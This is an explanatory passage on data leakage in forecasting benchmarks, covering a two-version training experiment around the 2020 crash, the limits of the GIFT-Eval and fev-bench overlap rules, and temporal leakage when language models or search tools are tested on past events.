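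Meyer and colleagues then tested whether a weaker signal would also leak. They trained two versions of a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices. The index data ended in December 2019 for the first version and in December 2020 for the second. Neither version was trained on the S&P 500, which both then forecast for 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 for the first version and 190 for the second. After that, the two were almost equally accurate.

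The second version was better in eight of ten training runs. If each version had been equally likely to be better in any run, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. All ten runs used the same crash and the same test series, so they do not show how large the effect would be in other crises. The Madrid result is much larger, but nearly all of its training series were closely related to the test series.

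Keeping test data out of the training data does not prevent leakage from other series from the same period. GIFT-Eval provides a training collection that does not overlap with its test data, and fev-bench replaces scores for tasks that developers report having trained on, but neither measure excludes these other series. The fev-bench rule also allows training on the same data at a different frequency, which Meyer and colleagues consider a form of leakage.

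Direct overlap between training and test data is hard to avoid. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 models and found that only 6% had never been part of any of these models' training data. They propose testing only on observations later than every compared model's training data.

When researchers test language models on past events, the models' training data may already include the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a central-bank statement from 2021. If its training data include commentary from 2022, it may remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI systems on past questions and allows them to use only information published before the forecast date. This works only if the models' training data also end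 before that date.

Search tools can leak later information too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018, and the results featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked pages. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. A question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no.

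Leakage changes the average loss differential as well as its uncertainty, so a bootstrap cannot correct for it. If one model's training data end later than the other's, the comparison favours that model on every series affected by a shock between the two end dates. Adding more such series makes its false advantage look more certain.

Testing only on later data removes this bias but leaves few dates, however many series the benchmark contains. *Reading or Remembering?* warns that a single economic series has too few observations to detect leakage by comparing forecast accuracy with and without the suspect model. Live tests avoid leakage, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes, ideally from several separate periods.
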